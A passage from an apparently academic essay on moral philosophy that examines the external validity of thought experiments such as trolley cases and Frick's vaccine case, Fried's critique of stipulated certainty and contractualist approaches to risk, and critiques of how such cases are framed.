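Wilson finds a similar gap in a thought experiment about vaccines by the philosopher Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated, and the authorities can produce only one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a limp for life. The second protects 999,000 children completely and does nothing for the other 1,000, who die. In one version everyone knows beforehand which children the second vaccine will fail, and in another nobody does.

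Frick uses the case to examine contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. If the 1,000 are known, each of them can object that with the second vaccine, she dies so that other children can avoid a limp. If nobody knows who they are, each child faces a 0.1% chance of death, and might reasonably prefer that to the certainty of a limp. The case helps to separate contractualists who look at each person's prospects beforehand from those who look at how people actually fare.

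Wilson objects that if the disease is infectious, most of the 1,000 deaths would not happen. Let R be the number of people one carrier infects when nobody is immune. If a proportion p of the population is immune, and people mix evenly, a carrier infects R(1 − p) others on average. The disease dies out once that number is below one, which happens when p is greater than 1 − 1/R.

For a disease with an R of 15, about as contagious as measles, the threshold is 14/15, or about 93%. Frick's second vaccine makes 99.9% of the children immune. A carrier would infect an average of 0.015 other children (15 × 0.001), so most of the 1,000 would never catch the virus. In the story, a child's fate depends only on whether the vaccine works for her, but in a real epidemic it also depends on whether it works for the children around her.

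This changes the moral question as well as the number of deaths. The children the second vaccine cannot protect no longer have an obvious complaint against it. They might even prefer it, because it surrounds them with immune children and spares them the limp that the first vaccine would cause.

Frick could repair the case by adding that the virus comes from drinking water and does not pass from child to child. Or he could have all 1,000 live in one village, where the virus could still spread even though the rest of the country was immune. Either change would make the deaths follow again and the case a fair test of contractualism. Wilson's criticism therefore does little to weaken Frick's theoretical argument. But it does show that a health minister choosing between measles vaccines could not rely on readers' verdict about the original story, even if every reader shared it.

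### Replies in defence of imaginary cases

Dowding accepts that imaginary cases can lack external validity but denies that this discredits the method, because philosophers use such cases in at least five ways. A case may illustrate a point, serve as an analogy, compare two situations, test a general theory, or represent the structure of a problem. How much external validity it needs depends on how the argument uses it. An illustration needs very little, since the argument should stand without it.

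Thomson's best-known analogy is meant to support a narrow conclusion. In a 1971 article on abortion, she asked readers to imagine that music lovers have kidnapped them and connected them to a famous violinist, who will die unless he can use their kidneys for nine months. If they may disconnect themselves, a person's right to life does not always include a right to use someone else's body. As Dowding notes, Thomson did not offer this as a full justification of abortion, and she went on to discuss how pregnancies differ from the violinist case. For example, the kidnapping resembles pregnancy after rape more than pregnancy after consensual sex, so she invented further cases for the latter.

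Dowding also considers it legitimate to compare trolley cases with one another. He describes Thomson's bystander case as a challenge to the external validity of Foot's explanation, which fitted her own cases but not Thomson's new ones. This exchange didn't require either of them to make claims about real railways.

Dowding concedes much more when people apply a verdict outside the story that produced it. His example is the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's tale of a brother and sister who sleep together once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Dowding thinks readers who accept all these details may well find nothing wrong. But in real life contraception sometimes fails, people reveal secrets, and nobody can be sure of the psychological effects. He rates the story's external validity as zero, even for the real situation most like it, and says the same might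 be true of every case built on certainty. Switch is such a case, and the legal scholar Barbara Fried has criticised the trolley literature for leaving out risk.

Defenders of invented cases often reply that physicists make unrealistic assumptions too. Engineers successfully use the law of the lever, which assumes a perfectly rigid beam and no friction. Dowding answers that engineers can calculate how far a real lever will depart from the ideal one, or know that the error is too small to matter. Nobody can calculate how far a verdict on Switch should shift when the bystander is unsure of the facts or has made a promise. Sartori (2023), in *Putting the ‘Experiment’ back into the ‘Thought Experiment’*, treats the external validity of a scientific thought experiment as a question of how accurately it represents its target. A moral case has to be specified further before anyone can ask how accurately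 it represents its target.

Dowding thinks an invented case can serve as a model for many others when its structure is simple enough to write down. He takes an example from the political philosopher David Estlund. A patient will die unless one doctor, Slice, operates and another, Patch, sews her up. If both do their part, the result is very good. If only one does, she still dies, and the result is worse than if neither had acted, for instance because the attempt causes her pain. Neither doctor has reason to act unless the other will, and the same is true in any situation with the same pattern of results.

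Even then, the structure does not determine who is to blame. In the hospital it might be the administrators, whose job is to see that doctors work together. In another of Estlund's stories, a group of drinkers fail to work together to free an ambulance from the mud, and there are no administrators to blame. Dowding infers that the structure raises a question about coordination whose answer depends on the particular situation. His best example of a transferable case is therefore less reassuring than it first appears.

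The philosopher Roy Sorensen was more relaxed, and thought "mild vigilance" was enough to keep users of thought experiments out of trouble. An example in his *Precis of Thought Experiments* suggests why someone might think so. Nietzsche had argued that everything that happens must eventually happen again in exactly the same way. Georg Simmel replied by imagining three wheels turning on one axle, at speeds chosen so that they never return to their starting alignment. Nietzsche claimed that repetition is unavoidable, so one possible exception is enough to refute him, even if the wheels resemble nothing in the real universe.

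Some trolley arguments have this form. If a theory holds that killing one to save five is always right, a single convincing counterexample refutes it, however strange the story. But according to Dowding, a case like Transplant can refute a moral theory outright only if moral theories resemble mathematical theorems. If they are more like scientific theories, one awkward case is only a reason for doubt. Either way, mild vigilance is not enough when someone wants to use a verdict as guidance. In the vaccine case, a reader could check every sentence of Frick's story carefully and still miss the problem, because finding it takes some knowledge of how diseases spread.

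### Wilson's translational model

Wilson thinks philosophers should keep using thought experiments, but should treat a judgement about an invented case as medical researchers treat an early laboratory result. If a drug kills cancer cells in a dish, researchers have good reason to pursue it, but no doctor prescribes it on that basis. It must first go through trials in animals and in patients, and many promising drugs fail because a body contains much that the dish did not. Medical researchers call the work of getting from laboratory to clinic "translation", and Wilson thinks ethics needs a similar stage between the thought experiment and the policy.

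In *Against external validity*, the philosopher of science Julian Reiss (2019) argues that asking whether a result is externally valid encourages poor reasoning about evidence, and that researchers do better to start with the system they are interested in. For ethics, this would mean starting with the hospital or the epidemic and using an invented case only where it helps with a question that arises there.

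Peter Singer's argument about a drowning child shows how much the starting point can matter. Singer observed that anyone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond should wade in to save them, even if it muddies their clothes, and argued that people in rich countries have a similar duty to help the world's poor. Dowding imagines someone who passes the pond every day and finds another child drowning each time. That person might do better to persuade the neighbours to help build a fence. Singer's judgement about the pond is still correct, since each child in the water needs rescuing. But someone who began by asking why children keep falling in would probably think of the fence much sooner.

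The comparison with medicine has a weakness, because researchers can count how many patients recover, but philosophers can test a moral judgement carried over from a simple case to a complex one only against other judgements. They can still check much of what those judgements depend on, as Wilson did with the spread of disease.

Someone who approves of turning the trolley might also approve of the official who closes a floodgate, saving a crowded district but drowning a man on the other side. Before relying on the comparison, the official would need to know whether the authorities had promised the man that his side was safe, as Thomson's mayor promised the picnickers. She would also need to ask an engineer where the water will go. If closing the gate raises the river enough to burst a bank upstream, she may have to leave it open even if she agrees entirely with the verdict on Switch.

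## Certain outcomes in the story, risks in the world

The bystander in Switch knows what each choice will do, because the story stipulates that the trolley will kill whoever is on the track it takes. If the official at the floodgate asks an engineer whether closing it will burst a bank upstream, the engineer will probably answer with odds. The choice between one death and five then becomes a calculation that can favor either option, depending on the probabilities.

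### Switch with probabilities

Suppose the man on the side track has one chance in ten of jumping clear, so diverting the trolley kills him with probability 0.9. The bystander has time either to throw the switch or to shout to the five. If he shouts, they all clear the track with probability q, and otherwise they all die. He can compare the options by their expected deaths, the average number of deaths if the same situation were repeated many times. Diverting gives 0.9 expected deaths, and shouting gives 5(1 − q). Diverting is therefore worse when 0.9 > 5(1 − q), or q > 0.82.

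In the usual version of Switch, each of the five has in effect no chance of escaping (q = 0), and the man on the side track is certain to die if the trolley is diverted. Suppose instead that his chance of dying is 0.9. If q is 0.5, diverting still looks much better, with 0.9 expected deaths against 2.5. But on a quiet line, where the five can hear a warning clearly, q might be 0.9, and leaving the switch alone would then lead to only 0.5 expected deaths.

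A fast trolley may also derail at the switch. Let d be the chance of this, and k the average number of people a derailment kills. A derailed trolley never reaches the man on the side track, so the expected number of deaths from diverting becomes 0.9(1 − d) + kd.

| Chance of derailment | Deaths if it derails | Expected deaths from diverting | Diverting is worse if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0.90 | 0.82 |
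| 5% | 0 (empty trolley) | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| 5% | 10 | 1.36 | 0.73 |
| 20% | 0 (empty trolley) | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| 20% | 10 | 2.72 | 0.46 |

If q is 0.75, leaving the trolley alone leads to 1.25 expected deaths. The bystander should then divert a trolley that cannot derail, but not one that has a 5% chance of derailing and killing ten passengers. If the trolley is empty, the chance of a derailment is one more reason to divert it. The usual story doesn't mention passengers or the condition of the track, and readers have no reason to ask about them because the story fixes what each choice will do.

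A real bystander would have to guess how likely each outcome is. Susanne Burri (2022), in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, questions moral theories that tie what people may do to the size of the risk they impose, because the available estimates are seldom specific to a person's own situation. For example, accident records might show how often railway workers jump clear, but not whether a particular worker is wearing headphones and might not hear the trolley.

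The calculation also leaves open whether expected deaths are what matters. At q = 0.8, the original example has a 20% chance that all five die and an 80% chance that nobody does. If each of the five instead jumps independently with probability q, expected deaths are still 5(1 − q), but all five die only about three times in 10,000, and there is a 67% chance that at least one dies. Someone who thinks a disaster is worse than the same number of scattered deaths will not treat these cases as equal. Someone who agrees with Thomson's later view that the bystander must not kill the man will object to diverting even when q is zero.

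### Fried's argument

The legal scholar Barbara Fried thinks that assuming outcomes are certain has misdirected a large part of moral philosophy. Her paper *What does matter?* (2012) lists what trolley cases have in common. Everyone knows for certain what each option will cause. The agent is an individual, not an institution, and the possible victims are identifiable people close by. The decision happens only once, so readers never ask what would happen if people applied the same principle thousands of times. Munindar Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, cites another feature from Fried's article, that the causal chain from decision to outcome is short. Fried used "trolley problem" for any dilemma of this kind, with or without a trolley.

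Fried suspected that these features produce many of the intuitions that philosophers attribute to moral principles. As evidence, she pointed out in *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts* (2012) that nonconsequentialists generally have no clear intuitions about ordinary risks, which lack these features. This is suggestive, but ordinary risks could also just be harder to judge.

Her companion paper of the same year, *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that no one is ever certain beforehand of causing harm. A gun may misfire, a diverted trolley may tip over before it reaches the one, and the five may see the trolley coming and move. Fried concluded that causing harm and imposing a risk are the same kind of conduct. Two drivers who pass cyclists in the same way both impose a risk, even if only one of them hits a cyclist.

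Apart from crime, nearly all the harm that people do to one another comes from useful activities that put unidentified people at some risk. In a Stanford Law School profile, *On Trolley Cars, Blame, and Other Diversions*, Fried gives the example of driving at 55 miles an hour. A limit of 45, 35 or 10 would save lives, but no limit above zero would make driving safe.

One principle that fits most people's verdict on Transplant is a ban on killing an innocent person to benefit others. In a large country, it is virtually certain that some drivers will kill someone this year. If the ban covers deaths that are certain only in this statistical sense, it prohibits driving, flying and building bridges. If it covers only the certain death of a known person, it never applies to driving and doesn't help in choosing between speeds of 45 and 55.

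The philosopher James Lenman argued, roughly, that individual drivers are excused because the risk each imposes is very small, but that governments must meet a stricter standard because their speed limits affect so many people. Fried replied that the small risk from each driver and the larger risk from the speed limit are two descriptions of the same journeys. If a vaccine kills one in a million people and ten million receive it, each person faces a tiny risk and about ten will die. It can't be right to approve of the programme under one description and condemn it under the other.

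### Before and after the outcome is known

Fried's main target was T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, under which we compare people's complaints one by one, and small complaints cannot add up to outweigh a large one. In one of Scanlon's examples, a technician named Jones is trapped under electrical equipment in severe pain, and freeing him would interrupt a World Cup broadcast. Scanlon thinks we must free him no matter how many millions are watching. Yet he also thinks that, with adequate precautions, we may build new transmission towers to improve reception, even though some of the builders will probably suffer injuries as bad as Jones's.

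The only basis Fried could find for this difference was that Jones's suffering is certain and the builders' injuries are not. She argued that contractualists have to decide when people can complain about a principle. As in the vaccine case, complaints can be based on people's prospects beforehand (ex ante) or on how they actually fare (ex post).

The railway example shows how much the timing matters. Suppose six workers have yet to draw lots for five places on the main line and one on the side track. Under a rule of diverting the trolley, each faces a risk of death of 1/6 × 0.9, or 0.15. Under a rule of shouting and leaving the switch alone, each faces a risk of 5/6 × (1 − q). All six should prefer diverting as long as q is below 0.82, the same threshold that counting expected deaths gives. Fried objects that the ex ante view usually reaches the same conclusions as adding up costs and benefits,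 the method contractualists wanted to avoid.

After the draw, the man on the side track faces a risk of 0.9 if the bystander diverts the trolley, and each of the five faces a risk of 1 − q if the bystander does not. If only the strongest individual complaint counts, the bystander may divert the trolley only when 1 − q exceeds 0.9, so the threshold for q falls from 0.82 to 0.1. At q = 0.5, all six would have agreed to diverting before the draw, but the man on the side track could veto it afterwards.

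The ex post view gives full weight to the complaint of anyone who will die, however unlikely the death seemed. A pedestrian whom a car will kill next year could then reject any principle that allows driving, since a ban would deprive everyone else only of convenience. Someone could veto almost any activity in this way, a result the philosopher John Broome called "moral gridlock". Scanlon avoided this by rejecting such a strict standard as "too confining", but Fried thought that doing so let small benefits to many people outweigh grave harm to a few.

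Many contractualists combine the two views, giving full weight to harms that are certain and discounting uncertain ones by their probability. Kamm's ambulance cases follow this pattern. She thinks a town may let its ambulance speed if this saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills. But she thinks it would be wrong for the town to agree in advance that the driver won't brake for a pedestrian when braking would kill five patients inside, because once the pedestrian is in the ambulance's path, the risk can no longer be in that person's interest. Fried answered that a resident had the same reason to accept both arrangements beforehand, and asked why the later, better-informed judgement should override the earlier one.

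Sophia Reibetanz devised a case that raises a problem for this combination. A hundred labourers are working in a field with an unexploded mine. One person can disarm it but will certainly catch pneumonia. If nobody disarms it, the mine will injure one of the labourers, nobody knows which, and the injury will be ten times as bad as the pneumonia. If the rescuer's complaint counts as 1, each labourer's is 10 × 1/100, or a tenth of that. The combined view therefore implies that the rescuer may leave the mine alone, which even its defenders find unacceptable.

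Fried concluded that if we use cost-benefit analysis for risks and keep other principles for harms that are certain to occur, those principles will apply to almost nothing of practical importance. Refusing to kill one person to save five does little harm overall because the choice almost never arises.

### Nonconsequentialist replies

In his review of *Facing Up to Scarcity*, the 2020 book in which Fried collected these arguments, Peter Vallentyne accepts that artificial cases alone do little to justify a moral principle. He adds that almost no moral philosopher thinks otherwise. Most test principles against judgements about both real and invented cases, and revise the principles and judgements to fit each other. Judgements about real cases can also be easy to manipulate and hard to generalise, though perhaps less so than judgements about invented ones. Vallentyne recommends considering more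 cases of both kinds.

Philosophers also have a good reason to stipulate certainty. Someone who attacks a person directly will probably hurt them, while a careful driver will probably hurt nobody. *On the Equivalence of Trolleys and Transplants* (2014) asks whether a direct attack is morally different in itself, apart from this difference in probability. Answering that requires a pair of cases in which the probabilities of harm are equal, and the simplest way to get one is to make every outcome certain.

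This justifies using trolley cases to find principles, but someone still has to extend those principles to risk. Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless attempt this in Lillehammer's collection by treating the imposition of a risk as a kind of harm. They argue that innocent people have a right not to be put at risk unless something important enough outweighs that right. They also defend a version of the doctrine of double effect for probabilities. A council that sends lorries past a school puts children at risk as a side effect. If it sent children across the road to test whether the crossing was safe, it would be using them, and on this view it would need a stronger justification even if the risk was the same.

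Nelkin and Rickless let other considerations outweigh the right, so they avoid a problem that Michael Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, raises for theories that give some reasons absolute priority. An absolute ban on killing is absurdly demanding if it covers every act that might kill, and irrelevant if it covers only acts that are certain to kill. Setting a threshold of risk creates other puzzles. If the ban starts at a 10% risk, it allows two independent acts that each carry a 6% risk, although together they carry a risk of almost 12%.

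If other considerations can outweigh a right, we need some account of how much benefit justifies how much risk. Fried expects any such account to turn into cost-benefit analysis. She finds that legal philosophers who say people must simply drive non-negligently define negligence by weighing the danger to others against the burden of precautions. Kenneth Simons disagrees about negligence, arguing that the ordinary moral standard is neither a utilitarian calculation nor an absolute ban. Under such a standard, someone could count a patient's need to reach hospital in favour of speeding but refuse to count the driver's enjoyment at all. This still involves weighing, but it does not count every benefit.

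Other contractualists embraced the ex ante view. In *Contractualism and social risk* (2015), Johann Frick set out to show how they can take the number of people affected into account without adding up those people's claims. On this approach, a policy must satisfy the strongest individual claim, measured by what each person can expect from the policy beforehand. Driving can pass this test without anyone adding up gains across people, because a typical person gains more from living in a society with cars than they lose from the small risk.

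For the railway workers, this answer gives the same threshold as counting expected deaths before the draw and a very different one after it, so it is not just a form of aggregation. But the difference appears only when people know that their risks are unequal. Fried accepted that such cases exist, and thought it might be fair to let a poor town veto a toxic waste dump if its residents would bear most of the danger and get few of the benefits. But most large public works burden some people more than others, and giving every such group a veto would bring back the gridlock. According to Vallentyne, Fried considered the newer ex ante theories an improvement, but still found it implausible that a very small sacrifice by the worst-off person should outweigh a significant benefit to a billion others.

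Contractualists disagree about whether to judge risks ex ante or ex post. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that the ex ante view has consequences many nonconsequentialists would find very hard to accept, and recommends the ex post view. *The Luckless and the Doomed* defends the ex post view as viable and looks for ways to keep it from forbidding valuable activities. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (2025) raises another problem for the ex ante view, which must explain why society should compensate the victims of risky but useful practices.

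*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints by objective risk, meaning the real chance of harm, whatever anyone knows about it. This could solve the case of the mine. If the labourers' routes are already settled, one of them is almost certain to step on the mine, and his complaint easily outweighs the pneumonia. But the proposal may give strong complaints to too many people. As Vallentyne notes in another context, if the world is fully deterministic, every objective probability is either 0 or 1, so the pedestrian who will die next year would already have a full complaint against driving.

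### Experiments with uncertain outcomes

Readers don't always accept that the outcomes are certain. In *It's Time to Retire the "Trolley Problem"*, a 2016 article in the magazine *Nautilus*, Matthew Sedacca describes a 2009 paper whose participants could tick a statement that they had not found the story realistic and could not take it seriously. About 5% did so in one study and 12% in another.

If the aim is to minimize expected deaths, such doubts justify refusing to push the man in Footbridge only when the push has less than a 20% chance of stopping the trolley. The push will kill him, so if it stops the trolley with probability s, it leads to 1 + 5(1 − s) expected deaths, against five for doing nothing. A psychologist could easily think that someone who refused for this reason was following a rule against killing.

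In a 2014 study, Katherine Kortenkamp and Colleen Moore gave participants a dilemma with guaranteed outcomes and then one with uncertain outcomes. They asked separately whether killing one person to save five was appropriate and whether it was moral. Sedacca reports that participants were less likely to answer yes to either question when the outcomes were uncertain.

Kortenkamp and Moore suggested that people who cannot be sure of the consequences may rely more on moral rules. They cited a 1992 study in which uncertainty made people pay less attention to consequences in choices unrelated to morality. But uncertainty can also lower approval among people who count expected deaths, since killing one person is harder to justify if it may save nobody. One way to separate these explanations is to make only the victim's death uncertain. People who count expected deaths should then be more likely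 to approve of diverting the trolley, because the five are just as sure to live and the one may survive too.

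## Whether the framing is neutral

Adding probabilities to Switch changes the expected number of deaths, but the six people on the tracks remain strangers with no history. Several critics think such a bare description is biased. It leaves out who has a right to be on the track, what people owe one another, whose job it is to prevent accidents, and who made the trolley dangerous.

The charge that the trolley problem's framing is not neutral combines three claims. The first is that the story leaves things out, which is true of every story. The second is that the missing details would change the verdict, and to show this a critic has to name one that would. The third and most serious is that the omissions favour a particular moral theory. This requires evidence that they consistently favour the same side, because a story whose gaps sometimes help consequentialists and sometimes help their opponents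 is incomplete but not biased.

### Rights, claims and responsibility

Allen Wood, a Kant scholar, criticised trolley cases in *Humanity as End in Itself*, his commentary in Derek Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011). Parfit had tested moral principles against a long series of invented emergencies. Wood objected that such cases give readers little to judge by except how many people will live or die under each option. They seldom mention what rights these people have, what claims they have on the agent, or who is responsible for the danger.

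A real railway has the features Wood found missing. A public body or a regulated company runs it and ought to keep people out of the path of runaway trolleys. Bystanders should not be able to reach the switches, and the law forbids them to touch the equipment. If six people are in danger anyway, someone has probably failed in a duty, and an accident investigator would start by looking for that failure.

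Some of these facts would change the verdict on Switch and others might not. If the company neglected its brakes, it should compensate the victims, and its directors may deserve prison. But the neglect wronged all six people equally, and the bystander still has to decide what to do in the next few seconds. If the five are the managers who cancelled the brake inspection and the one is the mechanic who warned them, many readers would no longer turn the trolley. A missing fact about responsibility matters most to the bystander when it gives the one person a stronger or weaker claim to be saved than the five have.

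Some critics recommend that philosophers spend less time on such choices and more on ensuring that people in real life always have other options. Kamm replied that this would not help anyone decide between moral theories. She is right, though safety measures such as improved brakes would probably save more lives than progress in moral theory.

In *The Lure of the Peak*, a review of Parfit's book (reprinted by The Great Ideas, 2022), Philip Kitcher thought that puzzle cases disrupt people's ordinary skill in moral judgement. He observed that when lecturers put one to an audience, only partisans of some theory answer confidently, while the rest sit in uncomfortable silence. If so, the confident answers may reflect the theories more than the cases. But Switch is a poor example of this, because most people without a theory answer it readily.

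### Whether only arithmetic remains

Roger Scruton thought the framing favours consequentialism. In *Parfit the Perfectionist* (2014), he called the effect of trolley problems on moral reasoning destructive. He believed that morality grows out of personal relations, in which people praise and blame one another and try to agree on what deserves either. In *On Human Nature* (2017), he complained that trolley dilemmas remove almost every morally relevant relationship and leave "arithmetic alone". Nassim JafariNaimi similarly argues that the framing supports an impoverished form of utilitarianism, the best-known consequentialist theory, which tells people to maximise total well-being.

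Scruton's example was Tolstoy's Anna Karenina, who leaves her husband for Count Vronsky. If Anna had reasoned that leaving would satisfy two young people and frustrate only one old one, readers would doubt that she was taking her situation seriously, because she would have ignored her marriage vows and what she owed her son. This is a good reason not to treat every moral choice as a sum, but it does not show that trolley cases make people do so. Scruton himself denied that someone who turns the trolley must be a consequentialist.

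If the simple framing left only arithmetic, people would give the same answer in Switch and Footbridge, since in both cases one death saves five people. They usually don't, and the puzzle is why. *Off the Rails* (Heywood and Reed, 2023) quotes the philosopher Guy Kahane and the psychologist Jim Everett, who write that the original trolley problem "assumes that utilitarianism is false". That is slightly too strong, because a utilitarian can accept that people recoil from pushing the man and try to explain why they are mistaken.

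Scruton notes, in a footnote that counts against his own view, that the utilitarian philosopher R. M. Hare regarded trolley problems as a last resort of people trying to resist utilitarianism. Hare thought that ordinary moral intuitions are suited to ordinary life and become unreliable in bizarre cases. So a utilitarian and an anti-utilitarian each suspected that the same stories favored the other side. The stories can favor either side, depending on how a philosopher uses them. Switch on its own makes counting lives look natural, but a reader who hears Transplant next is likely to conclude that counting is not enough.

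Still, a framing can be fair to utilitarians and their usual opponents and yet exclude people who reject something both sides take for granted.

### Amy and the Heinz dilemma

*Images of Relationship* (Gilligan, 2005), a reprinted chapter of the psychologist Carol Gilligan's 1982 book *In a Different Voice*, describes a child who would not accept the terms of a moral dilemma. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg devised the dilemma to measure moral development. In it, a man named Heinz cannot afford a drug that might save his dying wife, and the druggist refuses to lower the price. An interviewer asks whether Heinz should steal the drug.

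Jake, who was eleven, thought Heinz should steal the drug, because the druggist could get the money later from rich people with cancer but Heinz could not get his wife back. Jake called the dilemma "sort of like a math problem with humans". Amy, a classmate of the same age, said Heinz should not steal the drug but his wife should not die either. She suggested that he might borrow the money. If he stole the drug, she said, he might go to jail, and then his wife might get sicker again with nobody to get more of it. She thought Heinz and the druggist should talk until they found another way.

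The interviewer kept repeating the question, and Amy grew less sure of herself. Her answers scored a full stage below Jake's on Kohlberg's six-stage scale. Gilligan thought the interviewer had misunderstood her. The interviewer was asking whether Heinz should steal or do nothing, while Amy assumed he should do something and was considering what. She saw the problem as the druggist's failure to respond to a dying woman, and thought the solution was to make him, or somebody else, see the woman's need. Gilligan found in these answers the central insights of an ethic of care, which starts from people's responsibilities to those they are connected with.

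Some of what Amy proposed contradicts the story. In Kohlberg's standard wording, Heinz has already tried to borrow the money, and the druggist has refused to let him pay later. A philosophy teacher would correct her, as he would a student who wanted to shout to the five workmen. But the story leaves open whether one theft would be enough to cure Heinz's wife, and whether he would go to jail. Amy guessed that he might, and Jake guessed that a judge would sympathise, but only Amy's guess looked like an evasion.

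Jake did not think consequences were always predictable, either. He pointed out that an old lady might die in a crash because you gave her your seat on a trolley.

The interview is good evidence that a scoring system can favour a moral outlook, though one interview cannot establish how most people think. Gilligan chose Amy to raise a question of interpretation, not to prove a difference between the sexes. Kohlberg's highest stages are about justice, equality and reciprocity, so an answer about keeping relationships intact scored badly however thoughtful it was. This scoring favours impartial principles in general, not utilitarianism in particular. Philosophers who use trolley cases do not grade their readers on a scale, so the problem is less severe for them. But they often discard answers like Amy's as failures to understand the exercise, and so never learn how many people would give them.

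### Kutz on individualism, abortion and war

In *Deadly Drones, Killer Trollies*, a 2022 essay on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, the philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that the framing has a particular political slant. He begins with examples used to discuss abortion. In Foot's, people block one another's way out of a cave, and in Thomson's, the reader wakes up attached to a violinist. Kutz objects that such examples ignore pregnancy and its effect on women's social and economic equality, and so make a right to abortion look like a right to refuse help to a stranger. He considers this approach an extreme form of libertarianism because it starts by asking how people can protect themselves against other people's claims.

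Kutz finds the same politics, now stated openly, in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagined basketball fans who gladly pay to watch Wilt Chamberlain and so make him rich. He argued that to stop Chamberlain from keeping the money, a government would have to keep interfering with people's free choices. Kutz replies that the story leaves out the political harms of great inequality and the economy that gives the fans their incomes. An author can select the features that favour the conclusion he wants.

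Kutz's gravest accusation concerns war. Traditional just war theory lets soldiers attack enemy soldiers but forbids them to target civilians. Over the past two decades, philosophers known as revisionists have instead analysed war as a mass of individual attacks and acts of self-defence, and asked which individuals are "liable to be killed". They start with a story in which either you or an attacker will die, and most readers think you may save yourself. They then consider people who contribute less directly to a threat, such as a farmer who feeds an army or a taxpayer who funds it. If contributing to an unjust threat makes someone liable, civilians begin to lose their protection. Kutz connects this way of thinking with American drone warfare, including a strike that killed ten Afghans, seven of them children. The victims were relief workers and their families, whom the military had wrongly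 linked to a terrorist threat.

The argument about Chamberlain is the most convincing of these, since supporters and opponents of redistribution disagree about the very facts that the example omits. The argument about abortion is weaker. Kutz reads Thomson as defending abortion only after rape, although she also invented cases about pregnancies that follow consensual sex. He is right that neither she nor Foot discussed equality. But Foot used the same method and reached much more restrictive conclusions than Thomson, so the method alone did not determine their conclusions.

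Kutz offers little evidence that trolley cases influenced the drone strikes. He mentions that cadets study them at West Point, the American military academy, but the Afghan strike resulted from a mistake about who the victims were. No revisionist principle made relief workers liable, and some revisionists also deny that farmers and taxpayers are liable, arguing that their contributions make too little difference. Kutz could answer that stories in which everyone knows who the attacker is make it easy to forget that people can be misidentified. That objection is serious, but it concerns the assumption of certainty, which Fried had already attacked, rather than individualism.

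A trolley case can also support the opposite politics. *In Defense of the Trolley Method* (Stoner and Swartwood, 2025) discusses one by the philosopher Peter Unger. Bob has put his retirement savings into a Bugatti, which he parks beside a railway siding. A train is heading for a child on the main track. Bob could divert it into the siding, where it would destroy his car, but he lets the child die. Nearly everyone condemns him. Unger used the case against the belief that morality never demands large sacrifices for strangers, which a libertarian would want to keep.

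Anthropologists have a better example of how a description can leave out politics. As Heywood and Reed recount, Liana Chua and colleagues wrote about conservationists in Indonesian Borneo taking orangutans upriver by boat, in cages fitted with floats, to release them. A villager named Bapa Dini remarked that only the orangutans seemed to have life jackets, and that nobody seemed to mind whether local people drowned. A philosopher could turn this into a dilemma with one life jacket, one orangutan and one villager, and most people would give the jacket to the villager. But that answer would not address his complaint, which was that he and his neighbours counted for so little in a project that foreign organisations were paying for.

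The feminist philosopher Serene Khader calls a related fault "oppressive salience idealization". A theory has this fault when its description of the world gives undue weight to the interests and perspectives of dominant groups. She thinks the damage occurs especially when philosophers select and frame their problems. If so, adding detail to a case may come too late, because someone has already chosen the question to be answered, such as who gets the jacket.

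### Crain's three shortcomings

Guy Crain's objections in *Three Shortcomings of the Trolley Method of Moral Philosophy* (2023) are less political. He objects that trolley cases concentrate on high-stakes decisions, which most people rarely face. He also objects that the agent only seems anonymous. Readers supply the missing details, and Crain thinks they tend to imagine someone young, fit, male and from a rich Western country, which leaves other kinds of people out of moral philosophy. Finally, he argues that the cases misrepresent how people decide, because much real conduct comes from habit, social cues and circumstances that people barely notice, and people seldom choose deliberately between two listed options.

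Onora O'Neill, in *The Power of Example*, recalls that Peter Winch once attacked moral philosophy for choosing trivial examples, such as returning library books or annoying the neighbours with one's music. Winch also disliked examples that were described only in outline. Philosophers have since turned to examples with higher stakes, but they still describe trolley cases only in outline.

Stoner and Swartwood reply to Crain that invented cases are meant to test a particular belief that readers already hold, not to portray ordinary decisions. Transplant tests the belief that it is permissible to kill one person to save five. Even if every reader pictures the surgeon as George Clooney, they still judge that he may not cut up a healthy visitor, and that judgment still counts against the belief. To show how little the surgeon's identity matters, Stoner and Swartwood give her a biography, with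 a divorce, two children, student loans and a strained relationship with her Muslim parents, and ask whether she should murder a bystander for his organs. The passage reads like a joke because these details plainly have no bearing on the answer.

They also defend extreme cases with the Monty Hall problem. A prize is behind one of three doors. After you choose a door, the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another and shows that it is empty. Many people think switching to the remaining door makes no difference, but it wins two times in three. If there are a hundred doors and the host opens ninety-eight empty ones, switching wins 99 times in 100, and almost anyone can see why. Bob's Bugatti is meant to clarify decisions about a monthly charity budget in the same way. The comparison is helpful, but it makes the Bugatti case look stronger than it is. Anyone can calculate the odds for three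 doors and check that the extreme version has not misled them, but nobody can check their judgment about Bob that way.

The reply works well against Crain's worry about anonymity as long as readers of all backgrounds reach the same verdict. Stoner and Swartwood admit that readers sometimes disagree. Their students fill in thinly described cases from their own experience, and the details they add can reverse the judgement that the author wanted. Stoner and Swartwood regard this as a sign that the author has described the case badly. Crain's theory would also predict it, and only trying a case on varied readers can reveal whether it happens. A test of beliefs does not need to include habits and social cues. But someone who has corrected all her beliefs about killing may still behave badly out of habit, and trolley cases will not help her with that.

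### Leaving things out and making things up

Complaints that moral theories are too abstract are much older than trolley cases. O'Neill, in *Abstraction, Idealization and Ideology in Ethics*, notes that Burke, Bentham, Hegel and Marx, who agreed on little else, all made them. She replies that critics confuse abstraction, which leaves out something true without denying it, with idealisation, which assumes something false. If Tom, a welder with a bad knee, is standing on the side track and has some chance of escaping, "a man is on the side track" is an abstraction, and "a man who cannot escape is on the side track" is an idealisation.

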